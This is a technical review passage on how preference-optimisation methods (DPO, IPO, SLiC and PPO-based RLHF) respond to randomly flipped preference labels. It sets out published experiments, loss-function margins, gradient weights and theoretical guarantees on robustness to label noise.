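Chowdhury and colleagues trained policies with all four methods on flipped labels and scored the policies' output. The task was to continue a film review positively. The starting model was GPT-2 Large (2019), fine-tuned on reviews from the website IMDb. Each prompt was the first 20 tokens of a real review, and the model wrote four continuations, which made six possible pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues used a separate sentiment classifier to score the reviews and label the better one in each pair. They discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, kept 10,000 pairs for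 training and flipped 40% of the labels at random. Because the classifier's labels were correct by definition, the flipped labels were the only wrong ones.

They trained the DPO, IPO and SLiC policies for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, a little over one and a half passes through the data. For PPO, they trained a reward model for the same number of steps and then ran PPO once through the training set. The same classifier scored the reviews that each final policy wrote, with 1 as the best possible score. These were the averages:

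| Method | Mean score with 40% flipped |
|---|---|
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| PPO | 0.78 |

With clean labels, both DPO and PPO scored 0.99. With flipped labels, PPO came last in this test, even though it had by far the highest reward accuracy at the same flip rate in the experiment by Kong and colleagues. The spread of the scores suggests that almost every review scored close to 0 or 1. If so, the averages imply that about 22% of the PPO policy's reviews were negative, compared with 12% for DPO and 1% for a policy trained on clean labels.

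This result doesn't establish that PPO is worse than the offline methods. DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from 600 onwards, so a developer who stopped at step 400 would have ranked it below PPO. Chowdhury and colleagues report standard deviations across reviews, not across repeated training runs. PPO also has many settings to tune, and a single pass may have been too short or too long. Still, this is a direct comparison of generated text at a high flip rate, and PPO shows no advantage.

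The offline methods also did much better here than expected from their reward accuracy in the Llama experiment. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO ranked test pairs little better than chance in that experiment, but nearly nine in ten reviews from the DPO-trained model here were positive. Sentiment is a simple property that a model can learn from many examples at once, and the fine-tuned GPT-2 could already write positive reviews. Results for one task may therefore be a poor guide to how much damage the same flip rate does in another.

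### Win rates with GPT-4 as the judge

Liang and colleagues tested DPO and IPO, but not PPO or SLiC, on more realistic tasks. They trained the open models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on two instruction datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. For the instruction datasets, GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For TL;DR, it compared them with the chosen summaries in the test set. The table gives the win rates in percent, counting a tie as half a win.

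| Model and dataset | DPO, 0% | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | IPO, 0% | IPO, 20% | IPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 88.5 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 61.7 |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 45.2 |
| Llama-2, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 55.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 51.8 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
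| Llama-2, TL;DR | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 | 54.2 | 50.8 | 51.6 |

With 20% of labels flipped, the win rate fell by an average of 6.0 points for DPO and 3.2 for IPO over all six cases. The gap between their largest falls, 14.4 points for DPO and 5.0 for IPO, is much wider because of a single case, DPO with Llama-2 on TL;DR. With 40% flipped, the average fall was 9.9 points for DPO and 7.3 for IPO, with DPO falling further in three cases and IPO in the other three. IPO's advantage in reward accuracy therefore appears only weakly in the win rates.

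Differences of a few points in this table may be due to chance. The TL;DR win rates are all multiples of 0.2, so each is probably based on 500 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 4 points either way. This could explain why IPO's win rate for Llama-2 on TL;DR is higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%. The 90.6% baseline for Mistral on UltraFeedback is the published score of Zephyr-7B-β, a model that another team trained with DPO.

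These win rates can't be compared directly with reward accuracy, where 50% means the model has learned nothing. A model that learned nothing from the preference pairs would keep the win rate of its starting point, which the table doesn't include. Mistral still beat text-davinci-003 in 83% of comparisons after DPO training with 40% flipped labels, but some of those wins would have come from fine-tuning before preference training.

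Longer training increased the harm from flipped labels. With 20% of TL;DR labels flipped, Mistral's DPO win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three, and Llama-2's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. Without injected flips, Llama-2's win rate rose from 49.0% after one pass to 53.6% after two. The main results at the 20% flip rate were measured after one pass, so they understate the drop in win rate for a developer who trains for longer.

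Liang and colleagues also checked whether DPO's loss could reveal the flipped pairs, since a model that has learned the right pattern should have a high loss on wrong labels. They trained Llama-2 on TL;DR and found that only about 34% of the pairs in the highest-loss 20% of the training data were flipped. As training continued, the losses of flipped and clean pairs became more alike.

The main text doesn't give the flip rate for this test, so it's unclear how poor a result 34% is. If the rate was 20%, about 20% of pairs picked at random would be flipped, compared with 100% of those picked by a perfect method. If it was 40%, random picking would have done slightly better than DPO. The result may also understate how well the loss detects wrong labels, since TL;DR probably contains some of its own, and a high loss on one of those counts as a mistake here.

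A calculation by Liang and colleagues shows why clean and flipped labels are hard to separate by their loss. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the better response in a pair, and 30% of labels are flipped. The DPO optimum then gives the better response a 54% chance of being preferred, so a clean label has a predicted probability of 54% and a flipped one 46%. If the model's predictions are off by 4 points, a clean label on one pair and a flipped label on another can have the same loss. During training, predictions will often be off by more than that.

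The paper's own method, ROPO, changes the loss so that a pair counts for less when its label conflicts strongly with the policy's ranking of the two responses. It then removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and adds new pairs made with freshly sampled responses. Of the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, 60% were flipped when ranked by ROPO's loss, compared with 34% when ranked by DPO's. ROPO's win rate fell by at most 2.4 points when 20% of labels were flipped and 3.4 points when 40% were.

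The most useful result in this experiment for the comparison with PPO comes from a version of ROPO that has only the new loss, without the filtering or the new responses. On UltraFeedback with Mistral, its win rate fell by 2.9 points between 0% and 40% flips, while DPO's fell by 7.9. This version is fully offline and has no reward model, so training directly on the pairs doesn't necessarily cause a large fall. For two other modified versions of DPO, the average fall at 40% was 4.4 points for rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate, and 7.2 points for cDPO, which softens the labels.

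### Faster losses at high noise rates

Three or four flip rates are too few to show the shape of the decline. Gao and colleagues tested only DPO, but raised the flip rate in steps of 5 percentage points up to 50%. They trained T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on summaries and dialogues. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with their reward model, then flipped some of the labels. They used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of the starting model. They repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times.

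Each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. This acceleration is partly because a noise rate of ε scales the signal by 1 − 2ε. Going from 10% to 20% flips removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 30% to 40% removes half. The pattern was much the same for all three simulated types of noise.

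Preference training still improved the model at higher noise levels than you would expect from the reward accuracy figures. With 45% of the labels flipped, the trained policy beat its starting model more than half the time. With 50% flipped, the labels carry no information, and the trained policy lost more often than it won, so training on them made the model slightly worse.

The conditions favoured DPO. The model trained on pairs of its own responses, as DPO's derivation assumes. TL;DR has 93,000 training prompts, which at four pairs each would give about 370,000 pairs, some 30 times as many as Kong and colleagues used. With more pairs, random errors are more likely to cancel out. The same reward model also supplied the labels and judged the results, so any of its quirks that the policy picked up counted as an improvement.

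Gao and colleagues expected PPO, SLiC and IPO to behave the same way because all three essentially optimise the same objective, but they left this for others to test. Kong and colleagues' results don't settle the question because their PPO figures are for the reward model, whereas Gao and colleagues measured the policy's writing.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The experiments above date from 2024 and use models that are now several generations old, but newer work confirms that DPO is sensitive to flipped labels. Xu and colleagues flip labels based on the features of each pair. They report implicit reward accuracy and the win rate of generated responses separately, which avoids the earlier work's confusion over the metric. Among their baselines, accuracy fell fastest for DPO and SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model.

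*CompassDPO* (2026) found a similar pattern on safety data. The researchers randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a set of about 30,000 pairs and tested the models on clean data. All the methods got worse, and standard DPO was highly sensitive to the flipped labels. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), which used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, found that DPO variants with a more robust loss did better than standard DPO when many labels were flipped but slightly worse when few were.

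These three studies use DPO and its offline relatives as baselines, so they add no new evidence on how those methods compare with PPO. They also leave out two methods that combine features of PPO and the offline methods. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to fresh responses from the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value network.

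Kong and colleagues report a reward accuracy of 86% under PPO, and the figure would be the same for GRPO or any other algorithm that used the same reward model. The algorithms could still differ in how strongly they exploit the errors behind the 14% of pairs that the reward model misranks, and measuring that requires scoring the text that the trained policies write.

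## How each loss reacts to a flipped label

When 40% of the training labels were flipped, DPO ranked clean test pairs barely better than chance. A short calculation shows that, with unlimited data and random flips, DPO, IPO and SLiC don't give wrong labels enough weight to reverse the ranking while most labels are correct. The loss function would therefore not explain the DPO result under those conditions. The losses still differ in how much flipped labels reduce the model's confidence and in how strongly a single flipped pair affects training.

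### The best margin with unlimited data

Take a prompt with a better and a worse response, and suppose that a very large number of annotators label this pair. As before, p' is the share of recorded labels that favour the better response. Let h be the margin of the better response over the worse one, and f the loss. A label that favours the better response costs f(h). A label that favours the worse one costs f(−h), because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the margin. The average cost is

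p' · f(h) + (1 − p') · f(−h)

and training moves h towards the value that makes this cost smallest.

For DPO, the slope of the average loss is σ(h) − p'. It is zero when σ(h) = p', so the best margin is h = log(p' / (1 − p')), the log-odds of the recorded labels. The reward model in RLHF has the same loss and therefore the same best margin.

For IPO, the slope is 2h − (2p' − 1), so the best margin is (2p' − 1)/2.

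SLiC's loss is piecewise linear in the margin h. Between h = −1 and h = 1, the average loss has a constant slope of 1 − 2p', which is negative whenever p' is above one half, so the loss falls until h reaches 1. Beyond that point, correct labels add no loss, while wrong labels add more as h grows. The average loss is therefore lowest at a margin of exactly 1, whether 51% or 99% of the labels are right.

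The table gives the best margins for a pair on which all careful annotators agree (p = 1).

| Loss | No flips | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and the reward model | no limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| SLiC | 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the earlier example with p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the best margin falls from 1.39 to 0.75 for DPO and from 0.30 to 0.18 for IPO, and stays at 1 for SLiC.

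Every margin in the table is positive. Under random flips below 50%, none of these losses reverses the ranking of the two responses. The margin shrinks for DPO and IPO and doesn't change for SLiC. Tang and colleagues connect the preserved ranking to a known result on classification. The average of a smooth convex loss that slopes downwards at zero is always lowest on the majority's side.

Liang and colleagues use the same calculation to conclude that DPO "is not noise-tolerant", meaning that flips change the best solution. By this standard, IPO and PPO's reward model aren't noise-tolerant either. But in this example, flips lower the model's predicted win probability for the better response from 80% to 68%. The model still ranks the pair correctly, so this result can't explain why reward accuracy falls to near chance.

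Developers have limited data and usually stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee for these conditions. They assume that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two well-separated clusters with opposite preferred answers. The error rate on new pairs then stays close to zero up to a flip rate somewhat below 50%, and this limit moves closer to 50% as the number of training pairs grows. The guarantee covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, so it gives no reason to expect one of them to keep the right ranking while another loses it.

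### What a smaller margin does to the policy

The effect of a margin on the policy depends on β. With β = 0.1, a margin of h multiplies the reference model's odds of the better response against the worse one by e^(10h). The table converts the best margins at three flip rates into these factors.

| Loss (β = 0.1) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.5 billion | 1 million | 58 |
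| IPO | 55 | 20 | 2.7 |
| SLiC | 22,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 |

A smaller factor can change which response the policy is more likely to write. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a fixed amount to the reference model's log-odds. If the reference model strongly favours the worse response, this amount may be too small to make the better response more likely. Suppose the reference model is 50 times as likely to write the worse response as the better one. Without flips, IPO multiplies the odds of the better response by 148, which makes it 3 times as likely as the worse one. With 20% of labels flipped, the factor is only 20, and the worse response remains 2.5 times as likely. The implicit reward is higher for the better response in both cases, so the pair counts as correct under reward accuracy.

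If the flip rate ε is known, lowering β corrects for the flips in this example. Random flips multiply every best margin under IPO by 1 − 2ε, which has the same effect as raising β. At a flip rate of 0.2, training with β = 0.1 produces the same policy as training with β = 0.167 on clean labels. Lowering β to 0.06 restores the original solution, at least with unlimited data.

DPO has no such exact equivalent, because flips shrink large margins by a greater proportion than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, a pair with p = 0.6 keeps 59% of its margin, one with p = 0.8 keeps 54%, and one with p = 0.99 keeps only 29%. The model therefore loses much of the distinction between a response that is slightly better and one that nearly everyone prefers.

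At high flip rates, though, DPO and IPO have almost the same solution apart from scale. With the same β, DPO's best margin is 5.5 times IPO's at ε = 0.1, but 4.2 times at ε = 0.3 and 4.05 times at ε = 0.4. When 40% of labels are flipped, DPO with β = 0.4 would lead to nearly the same policy as IPO with β = 0.1. This follows from a more general result by Tang and colleagues, who show that near a margin of zero every smooth loss in the family behaves like a squared loss with a rescaled β. If IPO does better than DPO at a 40% flip rate in an experiment that gives both the same β, the solutions they would reach with unlimited data can explain the difference only through this scale.

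### Prompts with three or more responses

A policy gives each response one implicit reward, so the margins between responses must be additive. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. Flipped labels break this additivity. Suppose careful annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margins are 2.20 each, and A leads C by 4.39. With 20% of labels flipped, the log-odds of the recorded labels are 1.05 for A over B and for B over C, but only 1.34 for A over C. No set of three rewards fits all three log-odds, so the trained policy can only approximate them.

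If the data were unlimited and both methods reached their best solution, randomly flipped labels would affect PPO-based RLHF and DPO in the same way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy, even when the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the reward model's loss has a minimum at finite rewards. Any difference between them in practice must therefore come from limited data, imperfect training or the way the networks generalise.

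DPO and IPO still rank responses in the right order under random label flips if every pair of responses is equally common in the data. At DPO's minimum, each response's average predicted win probability equals its average win rate in the labels. Random flips move all these averages towards one half without changing their order, so the rewards stay in order too. IPO's solution depends on the same averages.

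SLiC can fail to preserve the ranking of several responses, although its margin for a single pair never shrinks. Suppose all annotators rank three responses A, B and C from best to worst, and each pair has the same number of labels. When fewer than a third of the labels are flipped, the margins that minimise SLiC's loss are 1 between neighbours and 2 between A and C. Above one third, widening the A–C margin beyond 1 adds more loss on the flipped A–C labels than it removes on the other pairs, so the margin stops at 1. B can then be anywhere from level with A to level with C without changing the loss, so SLiC never puts B above A but may not put it below. At a flip rate of 0.4, DPO still separates neighbours by 0.27 and IPO by 0.07.

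### The pull of a single pair

The best margin describes where training ends, and how it gets there depends on the gradient of each pair. Most explanations of noise sensitivity start with this gradient. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a general formula for losses of this type, in which an update raises the log-probability of the response labelled chosen and lowers that of the one labelled rejected. Both changes have a weight of −β · f'(h), where f' is the slope of the loss. The pull of a pair is this weight without the factor β, or −f'(h).

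Suppose the model ranks a pair correctly, with a margin of m in favour of the better response. If the pair is clean, its pull on this margin is −f'(m). If the pair is flipped, the loss is applied to −m, and the pull works against the correct ranking. In the table, a positive number means that the pair raises the better response's margin, and a negative number means that it lowers it. Numbers are comparable only within the same loss, because multiplying a loss by a constant has much the same effect as changing the learning rate.

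| Loss and pair | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| DPO, flipped | −0.50 | −0.62 | −0.88 | −0.98 |
| IPO, clean | 1 | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| IPO, flipped | −1 | −2 | −5 | −9 |
| SLiC, clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SLiC, flipped | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

DPO weights a clean pair by σ(−m) and a flipped pair by σ(m). The two weights are equal at the start of training. As the model learns the right ranking, the weight on clean pairs falls and the weight on flipped pairs rises. At a margin of m = 2, one flipped pair has about as much weight as seven clean ones. In a set of 80 clean and 20 flipped pairs at this margin, the clean pairs push the margin up with a total weight of 9.5, and the flipped pairs push it down with a total weight of 17.6.

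Liang and colleagues call this weighting aggressive and argue that it may amplify the effect of noise. They describe the weights correctly, but their conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the reward model in RLHF weights its pairs the same way, so the argument can't explain why DPO would do worse. Second, the harm that a flip adds to an update doesn't grow as the model learns. Under DPO, a flip changes the pair's pull by 1 at every margin, from 0.50 to −0.50 at the start and from 0.12 to −0.88 at a margin of 2, because the flipped pair's weight grows only as fast as the clean pair's weight shrinks. Under IPO, the change is always 2. Each change is twice the pull at the start of training, so a flip does the same damage under both losses relative to that starting pull.

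Under IPO, a flipped pair pulls the margin m down with a force of 1 + 2m, which grows linearly without limit. Clean pairs also pull the margin down once it exceeds IPO's target of one half. At a margin of 2, the 80 clean pairs in the example pull down with a total force of 240 and the 20 flipped pairs with 100, so most of the force against a large margin comes from correct labels.

With SLiC, a flipped pair produces a gradient of constant size 1 with respect to the margin until the model ranks the pair wrongly by a margin of 1. Clean pairs stop producing a gradient once the model ranks them correctly by a margin above 1, so among pairs ranked correctly by that much, only the flipped ones still affect training.

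Training settles where the two groups cancel out. For the 100 pairs with a flip rate of 0.2 and the same margin throughout, the balance looks like this:

| Loss | Margin at balance | Total from 80 clean pairs | Total from 20 flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.39 | 80 × 0.2 = 16 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 |
| IPO | 0.3 | 80 × 0.4 = 32 | 20 × 1.6 = 32 |
| SLiC, just below 1 | rising | 80 × 1 = 80 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
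| SLiC, just above 1 | falling | 0 | 20 × 1 = 20 |

These are the same margins as in the first table. At DPO's and IPO's balance points, each flipped pair must pull four times as hard as each clean one, because there are four times as many clean pairs and the forces have to cancel. SLiC has no balance point. Its margin rises slightly past the threshold of 1, falls back, and keeps hovering around it.

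At the start of training, when all margins are zero, a clean pair and a flipped pair push the margin equally hard in opposite directions under DPO, IPO and SLiC. The net push towards the right ranking is therefore 1 − 2ε times its value with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 60% at a flip rate of 0.2 and 20% at 0.4. SLiC's constant best margin gives it no advantage here, because flipped labels slow the model's progress towards that margin by the same factor, and a developer who stops after a fixed number of steps may never reach it.

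### IPO's finite target

Many papers describe IPO as a fix for overfitting. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) states that this was its purpose, and *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that IPO's more balanced training contributes to robustness. A reader could easily infer from these descriptions that IPO copes well with wrong labels.

When all the labels on a pair agree, DPO raises the margin without limit, whatever the value of β. This led Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues to propose IPO, which stops raising the margin at one half.

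Small samples of annotators often agree unanimously even when opinions differ across the wider pool. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, three randomly chosen annotators will all favour it about 51% of the time.

In a small test of this argument, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used three responses and labelled each of the three pairs once, so that one response beat both others. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO moved all the probability to the winning response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large. They also found that if a response never wins, DPO drives its probability to zero. Tang and colleagues repeated the three-response test with more losses and found that SLiC's hinge loss also kept the policy closer to the reference, so IPO is not the only loss with a finite target.

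IPO limits how far a unanimous set of labels can move the policy, which also limits the damage from a wrong label. Suppose a good response appears in only one pair and the label on that pair is flipped. If the model fits the label fully, DPO reduces the good response's probability to zero, while IPO with β = 0.1 lowers its odds against the worse response only by a factor of 148.

Capping the margin doesn't make IPO better at distinguishing right labels from wrong ones. IPO moves a flipped pair towards a margin of −0.5 just as it moves a clean pair towards 0.5. A model that could fit every pair separately would get all the flipped pairs wrong under either loss. The cap shrinks wrong and correct margins equally. Reward accuracy counts only whether a margin is positive, so the cap can't directly explain IPO's higher reward accuracy in the Llama experiment.

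Random flips also weaken the case against DPO. When a pair has many labels, flips make them disagree, which limits DPO's best margin to 2.20 at a flip rate of 0.1. This prevents the unlimited margin growth that IPO was designed to stop. The problem returns when each pair has one label and the model can memorise it.

IPO also restrains the policy only partially. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses but not how far each one moves from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the log-probability of the better response could fall by 20 and that of the worse one by 25. The margin would then be exactly one half and the loss zero, even though the model had become far less likely to write either response. The lost probability would go to other text no annotator had seen.

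IPO has a further weakness when margins vary between pairs, as they do in any real model. Because its pull has no upper limit, a few pairs can dominate an update, which is why statisticians usually regard the squared loss as sensitive to outliers. A flipped pair with a margin of 3 pulls with a force of 7, as much as 17 or 18 clean pairs at the balance point for a flip rate of 0.2. Under DPO, the equivalent is about 5 clean pairs. The flipped label accounts for only part of IPO's force, since a clean pair with the same margin would pull down with a force of 5.

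Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider their small experiments sufficient to prove that IPO is better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. They didn't add wrong labels, so the experiments support the claim about unanimous labels but not one about noise. Afzali and colleagues provide better evidence on noise, having trained Llama-2-7B on data with systematic errors. When 30% of the data favoured longer responses, IPO's win rate against the starting model's responses was 45%, compared with 36% for DPO. With 150 test prompts, this gap could be partly due to chance. On data with flipped harmfulness labels, IPO's responses were less harmful than DPO's at all three noise rates, but the size of the difference followed no clear pattern. These results favour IPO, but they don't show that its finite target is the reason, because the two losses also need different values of β.

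### SLiC's bounded slope

The slope of SLiC's loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however low a probability the model gives the flipped label, so no single error can dominate an update. This is an advantage over IPO, whose slope is unbounded, but not over DPO, whose slope also never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

Even when a loss limits the gradient from each pair, the combined gradient from many mislabeled pairs can still be large. To ignore a label that the model confidently contradicts, a loss needs a slope that falls back towards zero for such pairs. The Savage loss, which Tang and colleagues list as robust to outliers, has this property, but SLiC's hinge loss keeps its full slope on these pairs.

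SLiC's best margin stays at 1 because its loss has a corner there. At the corner, the clean pairs' pull can take any value from zero to its full strength, so it can balance the pull of the flipped pairs as long as there are fewer of them. DPO's loss has a bounded slope but no corner, and its best margin shrinks when some labels are flipped. SLiC's solution depends on which side has more labels, much as a median does, while IPO's depends on the size of the majority, much as a mean does.

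SLiC's margin, however, doesn't reflect how strong a preference is. The same margin minimizes the loss whether 52% or 95% of a pair's labels favor one response. The model therefore learns a firm preference even from a narrow majority created by honest disagreement, such as that between the two necklace buyers.

Without its fine-tuning term, the original SLiC-HF loss of Zhao and colleagues is lowest when the response most labels favor is 2.7 times as likely as the other. The reference-based version with β = 0.1 is lowest when the odds of that response are 22,000 times their starting value. A group of mostly mislabeled pairs can therefore move a SLiC-HF model much less. Flipped labels also don't affect the fine-tuning term if its target text comes from the original fine-tuning data.

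Following the majority label does harm when more than half the labels on one kind of prompt are wrong. Suppose 60% are wrong, and the model can recognise such prompts. All the losses then train the model to prefer the worse response, but to different degrees. If annotators were unanimous before the labels were flipped, DPO's best margin is −0.41 and IPO's is −0.1, so the small majority of wrong labels produces only a weak preference for the worse response. SLiC's best margin is −1, the same as if every label on those prompts were wrong.

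## Why accuracy falls before half the labels are wrong

With unlimited data and random flips, DPO, IPO and SLiC rank the better response in a pair higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. But in the Llama-2 experiment on Golden HH, DPO's accuracy fell from 93% to 53% as the flip rate rose from 10% to 40%. This is probably because the training set had only 12,066 pairs with one label each, so errors could cancel out only if the model learned from many similar pairs together.

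### One label per pair

Suppose all careful annotators prefer response A to response B, and 40% of labels are flipped. A developer who collects one label will get the wrong answer 40% of the time. A developer who collects five labels on the same pair and follows the majority will be wrong only if at least three of the five are flipped, which has probability

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.32

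The table shows how often the majority is wrong at other flip rates.

| Labels on the pair | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16% | 32% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.7% | 15% |

Getting the error below 5% takes seven labels per pair at a flip rate of 0.2 and about 65 at a flip rate of 0.4. The calculation with unlimited data assumes unlimited labels for each pair, but most preference datasets have only one.

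It is also hard to tell from a single label whether that label is flipped. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider an ideal observer who knows the true margin d of a pair, sees one label and has to decide whether it is flipped. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the observer is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 20% for a margin of 1.39, where four in five annotators prefer the better response. Identifying every flip among n pairs requires margins of about log n. For 12,066 pairs, this is 9.4, so annotators would have to prefer the better response by odds of about 12,000 to 1.

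The model therefore has to combine labels from different pairs. Suppose 25 training pairs each contain one summary that omits the forum post's question. A model that recognises this shared feature can use all 25 labels to learn whether the omission matters, while a model that learns each pair separately has only one label for each.

Older work on image classifiers shows that combining labels in this way can work as well as labelling the same item repeatedly. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) trained networks on handwritten digits, giving each image one correct label and many random ones. In one test with 2,500 correct labels, the researchers attached the random labels to other images instead, and the network did about equally well. But two handwritten sevens have more in common than most pairs of chatbot responses, so combining labels may be harder for a language model.

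### How much more data flips require

If each label counts as +1 when it favors the better response and −1 otherwise, flipping labels at random with probability ε multiplies their expected average by 1 − 2ε. The standard error of an average of n labels is at most 1/√n at any flip rate. Keeping the expected average equally large relative to this bound therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

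| Flip rate | Signal left | Data needed for the same precision | Clean pairs worth about as much as 12,066 noisy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times | 7,700 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 4,300 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times | 1,900 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 480 |

These figures are rough. They understate the effect of flips when nearly all annotators agree, because clean labels then have almost no random error and a single clean label may be enough to identify the preferred response.

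The digit experiments are a useful check on the rule. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of labels, including the random ones, rose from about 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of about 23. The share of correct labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, so the rule predicts a factor of about 21.

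By this rule, raising the flip rate from 30% to 40% quadruples the data needed. But the rule doesn't explain why the reward model in the Golden HH experiment did so much better than DPO. Both learned from the same number of pairs at the same flip rates, so the reward model must have made better use of them.

### Comparison with a learner that memorises

A learner could memorise every training pair and its label, then judge each new pair by copying the label of the most similar pair in memory. Even if the two pairs always have the same right answer, the copied label is wrong with probability ε, so the learner's accuracy is 1 − ε. More data doesn't help, because the learner never combines labels.

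| Reward accuracy on Golden HH | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising learner (calculated) | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| DPO (measured) | 92.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 53.2 |
| Reward model (measured) | 96.6 | 92.7 | 90.2 | 86.3 |

DPO's accuracy stays within 3 points of the memorising learner's up to a flip rate of 30% and is 7 points lower at 40%. The reward model's lead over the memorising learner grows from 7 points to 26. The reward model's 90% accuracy with 30% of labels flipped is consistent with the survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024), which describes reward modelling as relatively robust to noise of up to 30%.

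The pattern also appears on harder data. If the most similar pair sometimes has a different right answer, the memorising learner starts with a smaller lead over guessing, and flips still multiply that lead by 1 − 2ε. When the small model phi-2 was trained on OASST1 with DPO, its accuracy was 66.9% at a flip rate of 10%. From that figure, the formula predicts accuracies of 62.7%, 58.5% and 54.2% at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. The measured accuracies were 62.6%, 58.4% and 52.4%.

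This comparison of published accuracies with a calculation suggests that DPO memorised the labels, but doesn't prove it, because a model that memorises nothing can show much the same decline if it has too little data to find the pattern. A direct test would check how often the model agrees with the flipped labels it was trained on. A model that memorised them would agree with nearly all of them, while one that learned the general pattern would contradict most. The published results for Golden HH don't include this test. On TL;DR, a different dataset, the DPO losses of flipped and clean pairs became more alike as training continued, as expected if the model was memorising labels.

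DPO's accuracy can also stay well above the memorising learner's. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, using three random seeds at each flip rate. After two passes through the data, DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs was 66.7% without injected flips and 65.3% with 30% flipped. If DPO had behaved like the memorising learner, its accuracy would have fallen to about 57%. The Golden HH experiment used the same loss, so DPO's loss alone doesn't reduce accuracy to the memorising learner's level.

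### Guarantees for short training

Im and Li's theory, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, describes when a model trained with DPO, IPO or SLiC will learn the general pattern despite flipped labels. They study a simplified task with only two possible responses, both single tokens. One token is the right response to half the prompts, and the other to the rest. The network represents each prompt as a point on a sphere, and the two kinds of prompt form two clusters. The guarantee depends on how tightly packed the clusters are, measured by a parameter γ, and on the angle between their centres.

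All pairs have equal weight at the start of training, so the first update follows an average of the prompts' positions, each added or subtracted according to its recorded label. A flipped label gives its pair the wrong sign. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, the useful part of the average is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, while the random part shrinks as the number of pairs, N, grows. When the useful part is much larger than the random part, the first update points in nearly the right direction. The choice of loss affects only the size of this update, so one proof can cover all three methods.

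Im and Li then show that the boundary between the two kinds of prompt can turn only slightly during a limited period of training. Under SLiC, it doesn't turn at all until some margin reaches 1. Within this period, and with high probability, the error rate on new pairs is at most

c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

where c is a constant and d is the number of dimensions in the network's representation, 4,096 in the Llama model they used. This bound holds as long as

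ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

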